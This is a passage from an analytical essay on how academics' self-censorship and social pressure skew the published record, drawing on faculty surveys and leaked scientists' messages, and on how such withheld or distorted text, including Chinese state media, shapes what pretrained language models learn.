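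There is some evidence on academics, although it concerns their behavior instead of their beliefs. For *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe (2022) sent 11,450 American academics emails from invented students who wanted to discuss graduate study. Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a white one, while those who had tweeted were 1.9 points more likely to accept one with the Black student. So the tweets were informative in general. But tweets from the weeks after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when the pressure to speak was at its height, did not predict who would discriminate, whereas tweets from several months later did.

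This is what one would expect if reach and sensitivity matter as they do in Braghieri's model. The same sentence from the same kind of person was good evidence in the autumn but nearly worthless as evidence in June. Angeli and Lowe also found that original tweets added no information once they accounted for retweets, which draw less attention to the person who posts them.

### Whether readers make the correction

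The statistical models in the student experiment learned from cases in which the party and the donation were known, whereas an ordinary reader has to guess how the distortion works. In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) uses the term "biased decoder" for someone who may hold inaccurate beliefs about how statements are produced, and he looked for such people in his second student experiment.

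In an experiment first run in Santa Barbara in 2020, students saw how their peers had answered in public and predicted the average private answer. Accurate predictions raised their chance of a bonus. They were fairly good at predicting the average but much worse at saying whose answers had shifted. Most failed to name political affiliation as the characteristic that mattered, and the most common guess, that white students and men had shifted more than others, was wrong. As a result, they treated public agreement with certain political statements as much stronger evidence of a student's ideology than it was.

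The later version, with 656 students in San Diego, made the task harder by leaving out the two worked examples that had shown the Santa Barbara students how public answers compared with private ones. Some students also had to predict public answers before learning that a private condition existed, and according to Orlando, they tended to take public statements as authentic. When something did raise the subject of social pressure, the students this time overestimated how far their peers had shifted.

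Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, found a similar mixture of good and bad judgment with a different method. One group of students at the University of Arkansas made real choices, such as whether to give $1 to a children's hospital, and another group said what they would choose. In the hypothetical case, 75 percent said they would donate, while 62 percent of those making the real choice did. A third group predicted the real choices after seeing a sample of either the real choices or the hypothetical ones.

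The predictors who saw claims sensibly gave them less weight, but they didn't discount claims more heavily for actions that people tended to exaggerate about. They also gave no extra weight to unflattering claims. If fewer people than expected say they would donate to a sick child, that is unusually good evidence, because hardly anyone pretends to be stingy. Other students from the same university could easily rate which actions were socially desirable, and their ratings predicted which actions people would exaggerate about. The knowledge needed for the correction therefore existed in the population, but the predictors didn't apply it.

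Readers can also lose useful information by being too suspicious. Angeli and Lowe asked 1,752 graduate students to predict how academics who tweeted about racial justice would treat Black students, compared with academics who didn't. The average prediction was reasonably accurate, but about half the students thought the tweets were almost meaningless.

### Two fields with the same published record

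All of these readers could in principle have done better, because the experimenters knew the right answer. But a published literature may not contain enough information to infer the right answer. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 experts in a field believe a claim that is awkward to defend. Of these 400, 80 write in favor of it, 120 write against it and 200 stay silent. Of the 600 who disbelieve it, 300 write against it and 300 stay silent.

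In a second field of the same size, only 100 experts believe the claim, and nobody says anything they don't believe. Of the 100 believers, 80 write in favor of the claim and 20 stay silent. Of the other 900 experts, 420 write against it and 480 stay silent.

| | Write for | Silent | Write against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First field:** believers | 80 | 200 | 120 | 400 |
| Disbelievers | 0 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
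| Record | 80 | 500 | 420 | 1,000 |
| **Second field:** believers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Disbelievers | 0 | 480 | 420 | 900 |
| Record | 80 | 500 | 420 | 1,000 |

The two records are identical, so someone who has only the record can't tell whether 40 percent of the field believes the claim or 10 percent. More text of the same kind won't help. If both fields were ten times as large and people behaved the same way, each would have 800 experts writing for the claim and 4,200 writing against it. The reader would be surer of the proportions in the record but still couldn't tell how much of the field believes the claim.

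A collection of text usually leaves out the silent experts as well, so the reader sees 80 favorable opinions out of 500, or 16 percent. That figure is far too low for the first field and too high for the second, so a reader who suspects distortion doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down.

I could have chosen many other pairs of numbers, and a little algebra shows how many. Let *b* be the share of experts who believe the claim. Let *f*₁ and *a*₁ be the shares of believers who write for it and against it, and let *f*₀ and *a*₀ be the same shares among disbelievers. The record gives two numbers:

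8% = *b* × *f*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *f*₀

42% = *b* × *a*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *a*₀

The silent share is whatever remains, so it adds no third equation, and we have two equations with five unknowns. Even if we assume that no disbeliever writes in favor of the claim (*f*₀ = 0), any value of *b* from 8 to 100 percent fits the record. At 100 percent, everybody believes the claim, but 42 percent of the field writes against it. Without the assumption, *b* could be zero, and all 80 supporters would be insincere contrarians of the sort Chen and Ishida describe.

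A reader who knows the reporting rates can also infer more from one expert's behavior in the second field than in the first. In the first field, learning that an expert wrote against the claim lowers the chance that she believes it from 40 to 29 percent, and learning that she stayed silent doesn't change it. In the second, writing against the claim rules out belief, and silence lowers the chance from 10 to 4 percent. Knowing what each expert did removes 13 percent of the uncertainty about her belief in the first field and 74 percent in the second. A reader who has only the record can't tell which field's figures apply.

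The 120 believers who write against the claim may hedge more than sincere critics do, or leave clues in their data, as the sleep researcher did. The two records are identical only to the extent that insincere articles read like sincere ones. But the reader still has to interpret these clues. To treat hedging as a sign of hidden belief rather than ordinary caution, the reader must have seen some hedged articles whose authors' beliefs were known, and the text alone doesn't show what those beliefs were.

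### What outside knowledge would settle

A single reporting rate can be enough to infer how many experts believe a claim. If 8 percent of a field endorses the claim in print, and no disbeliever does, the share who believe it is 8 percent divided by the fraction of believers who say so in print. If a fifth of believers do, 40 percent of the field believes the claim, and if four-fifths do, 10 percent does. A rough rate is also useful. If the reader knows only that between 15 and 25 percent of believers speak up, the true share is between 32 and 53 percent, which rules out the 10 percent case.

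The reader has to know the right rate, though. In the first field, half of the believers and half of the disbelievers stay silent. A reader who learned both figures would expect half of the field to be silent whatever its members believed, so the figures would not help the reader infer those beliefs.

For some kinds of behavior, researchers can measure these rates directly. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compare what people say about themselves with records of what they did. Among businesses in Uganda that had evaded tax, 85 percent denied it. If honest taxpayers never falsely confess, then a similar survey in which 6 percent admit to evasion implies that 40 percent are evading. Bursztyn and colleagues insist on records for each individual because, as with the 1,000 experts, an overall total can't separate truthful denials from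 false ones.

There is no record of private beliefs comparable to tax records. The nearest substitute is an anonymous survey, which wouldn't have to be large. Of 50 experts picked at random from each field, about 20 would privately endorse the claim in the first and about 5 in the second. Candid answers would therefore distinguish the two fields, which no amount of published text could do. The answers might not be fully candid, however. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people may doubt a promise of anonymity, and that some give flattering answers even when they trust it, to protect their self-image.

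Another shortcut is to measure the reporting rates on one claim and apply them to others. That works only if the claims are about equally sensitive and reach similar audiences. Rates from a dispute about statistical methods would probably not apply well to a dispute about a widely prescribed drug. Rates can also change on the same subject, as the tweets that Angeli and Lowe studied became far more informative within a few months.

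## Evidence that academics' public statements differ from their beliefs

Many surveys have asked academics whether they hold back their views, but few have also asked what those views are. Silence skews the published record only if one side holds back more than the other, so researchers need both answers from the same people to detect a skew. Clark and colleagues asked both questions in their 2024 study of American psychology professors.

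### Ten taboo conclusions in psychology

Clark and colleagues first interviewed 41 professors about which research conclusions were taboo in their field, and chose ten from the answers. These included that biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people, and that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution. In late 2021 they sent a survey to 4,603 psychology professors, and 470 took part. For each conclusion, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true and how reluctant they would be to share their view of it.

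For every conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Their reluctance to share their views averaged about 40. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to share their view, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where professors who doubted the claim were more reluctant (a correlation of −0.56). Only two interviewees had called this claim taboo, and Clark and colleagues suggest that denying it may be the real taboo.

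This could skew apparent consensus. Suppose 100 professors are evenly split on one of these conclusions. Given the typical spread of answers in the survey, a correlation of 0.3 means that believers score about 20 points higher on reluctance, with believers at roughly 50 and disbelievers at 30. If each score is the percent chance of staying silent, 25 believers and 35 disbelievers speak, and 42 percent of the opinions expressed favor the conclusion. That share would be about 46 percent with a correlation of 0.15, and about 35 percent with a correlation of 0.5.

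Nobody knows whether reluctance translates into silence at that rate. If it does, silence alone could make an even split look like a moderate majority against a taboo conclusion, but it would not explain a near-unanimous literature. People who believe the conclusion might also publicly endorse the opposite view, or each person's silence might discourage the next from speaking, as in Kuran's theory. Clark and colleagues claim only that discussion at conferences, in faculty meetings and on social media may lean toward rejecting taboo conclusions.

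How they chose the conclusions also helped produce the pattern. They looked for claims that are risky to endorse, so it isn't surprising that the people who endorse them are cautious. Most questions in psychology have no answer that would offend anyone, and the survey doesn't show any skew there. It also measured reluctance rather than behavior, so a professor who scored 80 may have published her view anyway, and one who scored 10 may never have had a reason to mention hers.

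The professors also rated how much they feared different consequences of sharing their beliefs openly. They feared attacks on social media most, at 64 out of 100, followed by ostracism at 55 and pejorative labels at 53. Fear of dismissal averaged only 18. Tenure protects mainly against dismissal, and tenured professors were almost as reluctant to share their beliefs as untenured ones, averaging 40.0 and 40.6 respectively. With 312 tenured and 107 untenured professors in the sample, a true gap of much more than six points is unlikely.

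Few of the same professors wanted to inflict these penalties. Their average support for ostracizing a scholar who offers genetic or evolutionary explanations of group differences was 15 out of 100, and their average support for shaming one on social media was 11. They mostly felt contempt for colleagues who petition to retract papers on moral grounds. In Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring 'taboo' beliefs, survey finds* (2024), Clark concludes that a vocal minority has "successfully intimidated the majority of professors into silence."

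This could be pluralistic ignorance, if professors overestimate their colleagues' hostility, but their fear could also be accurate. A few dozen people can run a social media campaign against a professor, so she may rightly expect one even if nearly everyone in her department would disapprove of it. Some respondents may also have understated how willing they were to punish, because they knew admitting it looks bad.

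Only about one in ten of the invited professors answered. Clark and colleagues warn that some may have misstated their views even in an anonymous survey, or skipped the most controversial questions. Professors who believed the taboo conclusions were more reluctant to speak, so the survey may underestimate their number. But professors with a grievance about taboos could have been keener to take part, which would lead the survey to overestimate it.

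### How many academics say they hold back

Larger surveys cover more disciplines but do not link self-censorship to particular beliefs. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports a survey of 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges and universities, conducted for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). Thirty-five percent said they had recently toned down their writing for fear of causing controversy. When asked how often they felt unable to express an opinion because of how students, colleagues or administrators might respond, 27 percent answered "often" and another 37 percent answered "occasionally".

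Of the conservative faculty, 55 percent said they at least occasionally hid their political views to keep their jobs, compared with 17 percent of the liberals. Unlike Clark and colleagues, Honeycutt found that faculty without tenure were more likely to censor themselves in every professional setting he asked about. His survey included teachers who were not on the tenure track, who may have more reason to worry about their jobs than the psychologists did because a university can decline to renew their contracts.

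FIRE published a survey of 1,959 law faculty at 192 American law schools in June 2026. Hawai'i Free Press' summary, *Free Expression in American Law Schools* (2026), reports that 52 percent of conservatives and 17 percent of liberals hid their political beliefs to keep their jobs, almost the same as in the 2024 survey. On a broader question, ABA Journal's *Majority of law school faculty self-censor* reports that 72 percent of conservatives and 50 percent of liberals at least occasionally felt unable to express their opinions.

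Of the law faculty who answered, 57 percent were liberal and only 18 percent were conservative. Conservatives were more likely to feel unable to speak at times, but more liberals than conservatives felt this way, about 28 compared with 13 out of every 100 respondents. Among those who never felt this way, liberals outnumbered conservatives by between five and six to one, compared with about three to one in the whole sample. If only these people spoke, law faculties would seem more one-sided than they are, even though most of the missing opinions would be liberal.

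The law faculty also judged their colleagues more harshly than themselves. In FIRE's summary, 56 percent said colleagues would penalize a notably conservative job candidate, but only 22 percent said they would do so themselves. Professors might be overestimating one another's bias, or some might be hiding their own. Both answers could also be accurate, because if 22 percent of professors would penalize a conservative, a random hiring committee of five would have a 71 percent chance of including at least one of them.

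*Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics* (Whitford, 2026) reports the most recent of these surveys, in which the news site Inside Higher Ed and the firm Hanover Research questioned 1,665 faculty members. Twenty-four percent said they were holding back from researching or publishing on topics they would otherwise pursue. Forty-three percent were avoiding certain topics with students, and 47 percent were refraining from public comments outside their work, such as Facebook posts. Faculty with and without tenure gave similar answers.

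These answers suggest that academics are more guarded in posts than in their research, so informal writing may not contain the doubts that papers leave out. But many of the posts they withhold are probably about national politics, and the survey doesn't show how often they withhold posts about their own specialties.

### Pressure from colleagues, students and governments

In the 2024 FIRE survey, 85 percent of faculty said their college administration never pressured them to avoid controversial research. Colleagues may apply more of this pressure. In their 2023 paper on scientific censorship, Clark and colleagues cite a national survey in which 34 percent of faculty said peers had pressured them to avoid such research. Pressure from students seems to matter most in the classroom, where 42 percent of Honeycutt's respondents said they were likely to censor themselves.

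State governments have also begun to put pressure on academics. By late 2025, 21 American states had laws or policies restricting how public or private colleges could teach about subjects such as race and gender. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reports a survey of 4,003 academics conducted that autumn for Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education. Twenty percent of respondents, and 29 percent of those in states with restrictions, said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy.

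These laws mostly concern teaching, so researchers who avoid a topic because of them may be going further than the law requires. Some may be reacting to laws that don't apply to them. Given the two percentages, unless at least two-thirds of the respondents worked in the 21 states, some researchers elsewhere also avoided topics because of state policy. Those researchers may have been thinking of other policies, or of bills that their own legislatures might pass.

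The odds of avoiding a topic were more than twice as high for researchers in education and nursing as for social scientists, and about a third as high for mathematicians. Federal decisions added to the pressure. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation canceled or suspended 7,840 grants, and 8 percent of the respondents lost a federal grant that year. Ruediger and colleagues cite data from *Nature* showing that the cancellations disproportionately affected research on diversity, LGBTQ people, vaccination policy and global warming.

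When one researcher loses a grant, others have a reason to choose safer subjects, though the loss itself isn't self-censorship. Someone who avoids a subject altogether leaves no evidence of her view, and she may never form one to hide.

In the psychology survey, men were more reluctant than women to discuss most of the taboo conclusions, and also more likely to believe most of them. In the Ithaka survey, men were less likely than women to have avoided a topic because of state policy. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the contrast is only a hint that different kinds of pressure silence different groups.

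Honeycutt quotes faculty who felt pressure from several directions. A Michigan professor said that nobody could question diversity programs. An untenured Black professor in the South feared a backlash from a conservative legislature. An Illinois professor feared that strangers would publish their personal details, and so didn't sign a letter supporting a ceasefire in Palestine. Seventy percent of all respondents found it difficult to talk openly about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on campus, though people on either side or both could have been holding back.

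The direction also varies between countries. In 2019 the political scientist Pippa Norris collected 2,446 responses from political scientists in 102 countries, and she described the survey in *Closed Minds*. Her later article *Cancel Culture* (2023) used the same survey and found that right-wing scholars were the most likely to report a worsening climate in wealthy, socially liberal countries, while left-wing scholars were the most likely to do so in Nigeria, where traditional moral values are more widespread. Times Higher Education reports that she found the same pattern as in Nigeria when she combined the answers from all 78 developing countries. Nigeria was the only one with more than 70 respondents, so she had little evidence about any other single developing country.

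Norris connects this contrast to the "spiral of silence," a theory by political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. In this theory, people who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes the minority look smaller than it is and discourages its other members from speaking. In a second paper, *Cancel culture*, Norris used a 2023 survey of almost 2,000 political scientists in around 100 countries and again found that scholars with minority views were reluctant to challenge the majority.

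If this is right, shifting all academics' public statements in the same political direction would not recover what they think. Clark and colleagues' findings might give some support to the assumption that American psychologists' private views are to the right of their public statements. But that assumption would be wrong for a Florida education researcher who has dropped a study of racial inequality, and probably for a political scientist in Nigeria.

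### Who answers the surveys

All of the American surveys had low response rates.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Rate | Restraint reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 2021 | 4,603 | 470 | 10.2% | Average reluctance of about 40 out of 100 |
| Honeycutt, 2024 | 112,510 | 6,269 | 5.6% | 35% toned down their writing |
| Ruediger and colleagues, 2025 | 225,663 | 4,003 | 1.8% | 20% avoided topics because of state policy |
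| Whitford, 2026 | 100,296 | 1,665 | 1.7% | 24% held back research or publications |

Ruediger and colleagues report a response rate of 2.98 percent, but that figure appears to include responses they discarded when they cleaned the data. The 4,003 responses they analyzed amount to 1.8 percent of the addresses.

A low response rate does not by itself make a survey wrong. According to Social Science Space's summary of a volume of research on the problem, response rates are a poor indicator of bias, though more nonresponse makes bias more likely. The bias depends on whether people who hold back their views were more or less willing to answer than everyone else.

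Whitford reports a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. If academics who were holding back research were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be about 14 percent instead of 24. If they were half as likely to answer, it would be about 39 percent. Either seems possible. A survey about self-censorship attracts people who are angry about it, but one professor told Honeycutt about waiting two weeks before daring to fill in the form.

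Inviting more faculty wouldn't solve the problem of nonresponse. According to *2026 Faculty Survey* (Honeycutt, 2026), FIRE is now contacting faculty at over 400 institutions for a survey that closes in January 2027. If 5 percent respond, the margin of error will shrink, but the rest could still differ from those who answered. Intensive follow-up with a small random sample of nonrespondents would probably reveal more.

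### What the surveys ask

The sponsors' interests are easiest to see in the questions. FIRE, which campaigns and sues on behalf of people whose speech it believes institutions have punished, asks about hiding political views and about mandatory diversity statements. In Inside Higher Ed, Colm O'Muircheartaigh, a survey methodologist at the University of Chicago, criticized an earlier FIRE faculty survey. He was concerned that FIRE had tested the questions only on members of its own faculty network, and he called the response rate appalling.

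Ruediger and colleagues asked researchers whether they had avoided topics because of state law or policy, but not because of colleagues or students. The survey had no option for someone who dropped a project after a warning from her department head. Each survey mostly detects the kind of pressure its questions cover, so comparing the surveys' percentages can't show whether legislators or colleagues silence more people.

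The word "self-censorship" covers a lot of behavior. Honeycutt defined it for respondents as refraining from sharing views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. This definition excludes silence out of politeness, but it puts a professor who fears exclusion from a party in the same category as one who fears prosecution. The question about toning down writing is even broader. It includes an author who removes an exaggerated claim because it would cause a pointless argument, though the change may have made her writing more accurate.

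Critics also object that nobody is entitled to be free of social consequences. In response to the law-faculty survey, a writer at the legal news site Above the Law argued that much supposed censorship of conservatives is just other people disliking what they say. That is a reasonable argument about who deserves sympathy, but if a law professor keeps a view to herself to avoid her colleagues' dislike, her public statements misrepresent her beliefs whether or not that dislike is fair.

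Academics may hide their beliefs even if their fear of retaliation is mistaken. In the opinion article *Law Professors Say They Support Free Speech*, Honeycutt quotes a junior law professor who regularly hides beliefs from colleagues out of fear of retaliation, "whether justified or unjustified." Nobody had disciplined him or complained about him.

The wording of a question can change the result. One of Norris's three questions in the 2019 survey was about pressure to be "politically correct." Academe Blog's *Cancel Culture in Political Science* (2020) objected that people associate this phrase with censorship by the left, and said that a more neutral question about academic freedom to teach and research produced radically different results. In a column on her 2023 survey, Norris warned that media debates and political polarization may color answers to surveys about academic freedom, though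 she was referring to surveys of students.

FIRE's comparison with the 1950s is weaker than its headline suggests. Near the end of the McCarthy era, when American academics could lose their jobs over suspected communist sympathies, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens asked them the same question about toning down their writing. Nine percent said yes, compared with 35 percent in 2024, and FIRE concludes that faculty are now four times more likely to censor themselves.

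The earlier survey covered only social scientists, while Honeycutt's covered nearly all undergraduate departments. Lazarsfeld and Thielens also had people interviewed in person, and it may be harder to admit to timidity face to face than on an anonymous web form, especially during a period of political investigations. Their survey missed academics who had already lost their jobs. People today also write far more that strangers can see, so they have more occasions to tone something down. Restraint may well have increased, but we can't tell from these two numbers by how much.

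The most serious limitation of this evidence for judging what experts believe is that people who admit to holding back don't reveal what they held back. The 24 percent in the Hanover survey who avoided research topics could include people on both sides of every dispute. Only Clark and colleagues asked about specific beliefs, and they covered ten claims in one discipline.

Many of the questions also concern political opinions, which often have little to do with a person's expertise. The FIRE figures don't separate a chemist who hides how she votes, which doesn't distort the chemistry literature, from a law professor who conceals doubts about a constitutional doctrine, which does distort the legal literature. None of these surveys asked medical researchers whether they privately doubt a treatment they recommend in print, so there is no estimate of how common the imaginary sleep researcher's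 situation is.

Even anonymous answers may understate how many people hide something. Admissions of questionable research practices rose when the behavioral scientist Leslie John and her colleagues gave psychologists an incentive to answer truthfully.

### The messages about the origin of SARS-CoV-2

Braghieri randomly assigned students to give their opinions either privately or publicly, which let him compare the two. For working scientists, the closest equivalent is often private correspondence that later became public. Such correspondence exists for *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a paper that Kristian Andersen and four other scientists published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. They wrote that the virus was not a laboratory construct and that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

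Several weeks earlier, on January 31, Andersen had emailed Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute. Andersen wrote that some features of the virus "(potentially) look engineered," and that he and three colleagues found its genome inconsistent with what they would expect from evolution. He added that further analysis could still change their opinions. In early February he told his co-authors in a private chat that a lab escape was "so friggin' likely," because scientists were already doing this type of work and the molecular data fit that explanation.

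Another author, Andrew Rambaut, predicted a political uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. Since there was no evidence of a specifically engineered virus, he proposed saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and were content to attribute the virus to natural processes. Andersen called this reasonable, though he disliked mixing politics with science. These chat messages became public in 2023 during an investigation by a Republican-led U.S. House subcommittee.

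Andersen and a co-author, Robert Garry, told the subcommittee that evidence had changed their minds, particularly the coronaviruses found in pangolins. Part of the new virus's surface protein had seemed suspicious because it binds unusually well to human cells, but a pangolin virus had an almost identical part, which showed that the feature could arise in nature. Andersen described the episode as an ordinary case of scientists forming a hypothesis, testing it and rejecting it.

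The change between January and March is weak evidence of falsification. Andersen had said at the start that his opinion might change, and scientists who update quickly on new data would show the same pattern. Detecting falsification requires comparing private beliefs with public statements made at the same time.

Rambaut's message is more informative because it shows that he considered the political consequences while deciding what to write. But he also gave a scientific reason, the lack of evidence for engineering, and the message doesn't show whether he would have proposed different wording without the political risk. His proposed wording, that the available data can't distinguish two explanations, was also more modest than the published claim that one of them is implausible.

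A later message comes closer to showing a gap between what Andersen published and what he believed. In April 2020, about a month after the paper appeared, he told his co-authors that he was still not fully convinced that no culture was involved, meaning he thought the virus might have passed through cells in a laboratory. The pangolin data can't explain this doubt, because they were already in the published paper.

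However, someone can find a scenario implausible without being fully convinced that it didn't happen. The paper acknowledged that it was then impossible to prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin. The messages suggest that at least one author was less confident in private than the paper's strongest sentence implied, which is a less serious charge than that the authors believed the opposite of what they published. The messages don't establish where the virus came from.

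Private messages also don't always reflect what people believe. People exaggerate in chats, try out ideas they don't believe and try to impress colleagues. And these messages became public because the paper was already controversial, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientists overstate their confidence. That would require correspondence about a random sample of papers, with the authors' consent.

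### The dismissals at OpenAI

A recent dispute in AI research produced testimony about pressure, but no similar record of private opinions. The Associated Press reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust." OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

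The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

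The researchers, who lost their jobs, and OpenAI are both defending their reputations, so both have an interest in how outsiders see the dispute. Their statements also address why the dismissals happened, not how they affected other employees. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who don't know what the investigation found might conclude that disagreement is dangerous and become more careful. If the researchers are right, some colleagues might still speak up, perhaps because they could easily find work elsewhere. To learn whether the dismissals changed what employees say about safety, someone would have to ask them anonymously what they believe and compare the answers with their public statements before and after October 2026.

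## How withheld and distorted text affects pretraining

Suppose sleep researchers' articles make the insomnia drug look better than the researchers privately think it is. A model pretrained on those articles learns their favorable balance as it learns to predict their text.

Imagine that 100 passages in the training text begin "After the first month, the drug". In 90 of them the next word is "works," and in the other 10 it is "fades." For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. The loss is 0.15 bits if that probability was 90 percent, 1 bit if it was 50 percent, and 3.3 bits if it was 10 percent.

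A model that gives each word 50 percent has an average loss of 1 bit. If it gives "works" 90 percent and "fades" 10 percent, the average falls to 0.47. Moving to 99 and 1 percent raises it again to 0.68, because the ten passages with "fades" become very expensive. In general, if a share *p* of the passages continue with "works" and the model gives that word a probability of *q*, the average loss is

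−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The best predictor is therefore the model that reproduces the proportions in the text.

A researcher who doubts the drug but writes nothing is in neither the 90 passages nor the 10. The algorithm adjusts the weights only in response to words that appear, so it makes no adjustment for an article she decided not to write. Nothing in these passages distinguishes unpublished doubt from an absence of doubt.

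Real models match the proportions in their training text only roughly, and they learn different proportions for different contexts, such as journal articles and forum threads. When a prompt opens like one of these, the model's predictions reflect that kind of text. The output can also be more one-sided than the training text. If a developer sets the model to always produce the most likely word, it will produce "works" every time, even though one passage in ten said otherwise.

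### Omission, false statement and repetition

In the earlier example of 100 specialists, 60 trusted the drug and 40 doubted it. When 30 of the doubters kept silent (omission), the share of published opinions that expressed doubt fell to one in seven. When those 30 endorsed the drug instead (false statement), the share fell to one in ten.

Repetition of the safe view can do as much damage as omission, even if no specialist hides anything. Suppose all 40 doubters publish their doubts, but textbooks, health websites and patient leaflets restate each endorsement three times and don't restate the doubts. Then 240 texts endorse the drug and 40 doubt it, so the doubting share is again one in seven. The people who write the leaflets may have no private view of the drug. Silence, false endorsement and repetition can also combine. If 15 doubters keep silent, 15 endorse the drug and every endorsement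 is still restated three times, only 10 of 310 texts express doubt, or about 3 percent.

We can't tell from the share of doubting texts whether silence, false endorsement or repetition produced it, just as we couldn't tell the two fields of 1,000 experts apart by their identical records. But each changes the training data differently. When a doubter stays silent, the data lacks her reasons as well as her conclusion, so the model has fewer examples of how to argue that the patients who dropped out matter. A false endorsement may add new arguments for the safe view, while repetition mostly rewords old ones.

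Developers already remove duplicate documents, but this doesn't catch a leaflet that paraphrases a guideline. Removing paraphrases as well would discard useful evidence, because ten laboratories that independently confirm a result also produce ten similar texts, which should count for more than one.

### Errors that agree with one another

A model might still favor true statements over false ones if the true ones fit together better. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models and 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

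When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution a 59 percent share, while the three smaller ones showed no preference for it. When all the errors on a type of problem followed a single false rule, no model favored the correct solution. Its share was 44 to 49 percent, and closer to half after Krestnikov adjusted for the false solutions being slightly shorter. In a further test on models with up to 3 billion weights, the correct solution's share fell from about 55 percent to about 43 percent when the models could learn which wrong answer would accompany each problem.

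Experts who hide a doubt for the same reason err in the same direction and probably use similar arguments, so their text is more like the false rule than like random errors. The comparison is loose, though, because the only evidence against the false rule was the correct solutions, whereas a false claim about a drug may conflict with trial data, patients' accounts and pharmacology elsewhere in the corpus. Commercial models are also much larger than the ones tested. And a consistent error did not always prevail. With one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, the correct solution got 56 percent at the largest of the four model sizes, which Krestnikov could not explain.

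The experiment also revealed a measurement problem that matters for opinions. If the correct answer always takes one form and the errors take many, a model that only reproduces frequencies will assign the correct answer a higher probability than any particular error. The same effect can favor a safe view. Suppose that 40 texts repeat a guideline's endorsement of a drug in nearly the same words, while 60 doubt the drug, 15 for each of four reasons. The endorsement is then the most likely single continuation, even though most of the texts reject it.

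### State media in Chinese training text

The best causal evidence that distorted text changes a model's answers concerns governments rather than professions. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that trace government-controlled news from training text to chatbot answers.

They began with CulturaX, a public collection of multilingual web text for training models. By looking for shared five-word sequences, they matched 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. The share within a subject is more informative about a model's answers on that subject, because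 text about football or cooking does little to counterbalance text about the Communist Party.

Companies could have filtered out state media before training, so Waight and colleagues next looked for traces of it in commercial models. When given the first half of phrases distinctive of state media, the models produced the expected second half 3 to 10 percent of the time. The models completed phrases from ordinary web pages no more often. They had evidently learned some of the language of state media, though these completions don't show that it affects their answers to other questions.

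To test the effect on answers, the researchers continued pretraining Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-13b on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answer to a political question in Chinese was more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 percent. The researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, gives an example. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that "China is an autocratic country." After the extra training, it answered that "China is not an autocratic country" and described Chinese socialism as a form of democracy.

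The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers shifted, but not by how much. The researchers also warn that the text a model learns from last tends to influence it most. The 6,400 articles came at the end of training, so the same number spread throughout ordinary pretraining would probably have had less effect. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This suggests that a slant in one language's literature could reach people who never read that language.

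Two more studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their main language. The models' answers were more favorable to a country's government in its own language than in English if its press was less free, but the language made little difference if the press was very free. The models were outdated by the time *Nature* published the study, so the researchers repeated it for 38 countries with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and the pattern held, according to Good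 Authority.

A comparison between countries can't establish the cause by itself. Developers may have less feedback from speakers of Turkmen than of Danish, for example, and many people in censored countries may sincerely support their governments. Good Authority acknowledges that none of the studies is conclusive alone. The argument depends on their combined findings: the text is in a public corpus, commercial models can reproduce parts of it, adding it changes a model's answers, and the commercial models' answers differ in the expected direction. Only the retraining experiment isolates the effect of text on answers, and it didn't measure what the journalists privately believed.

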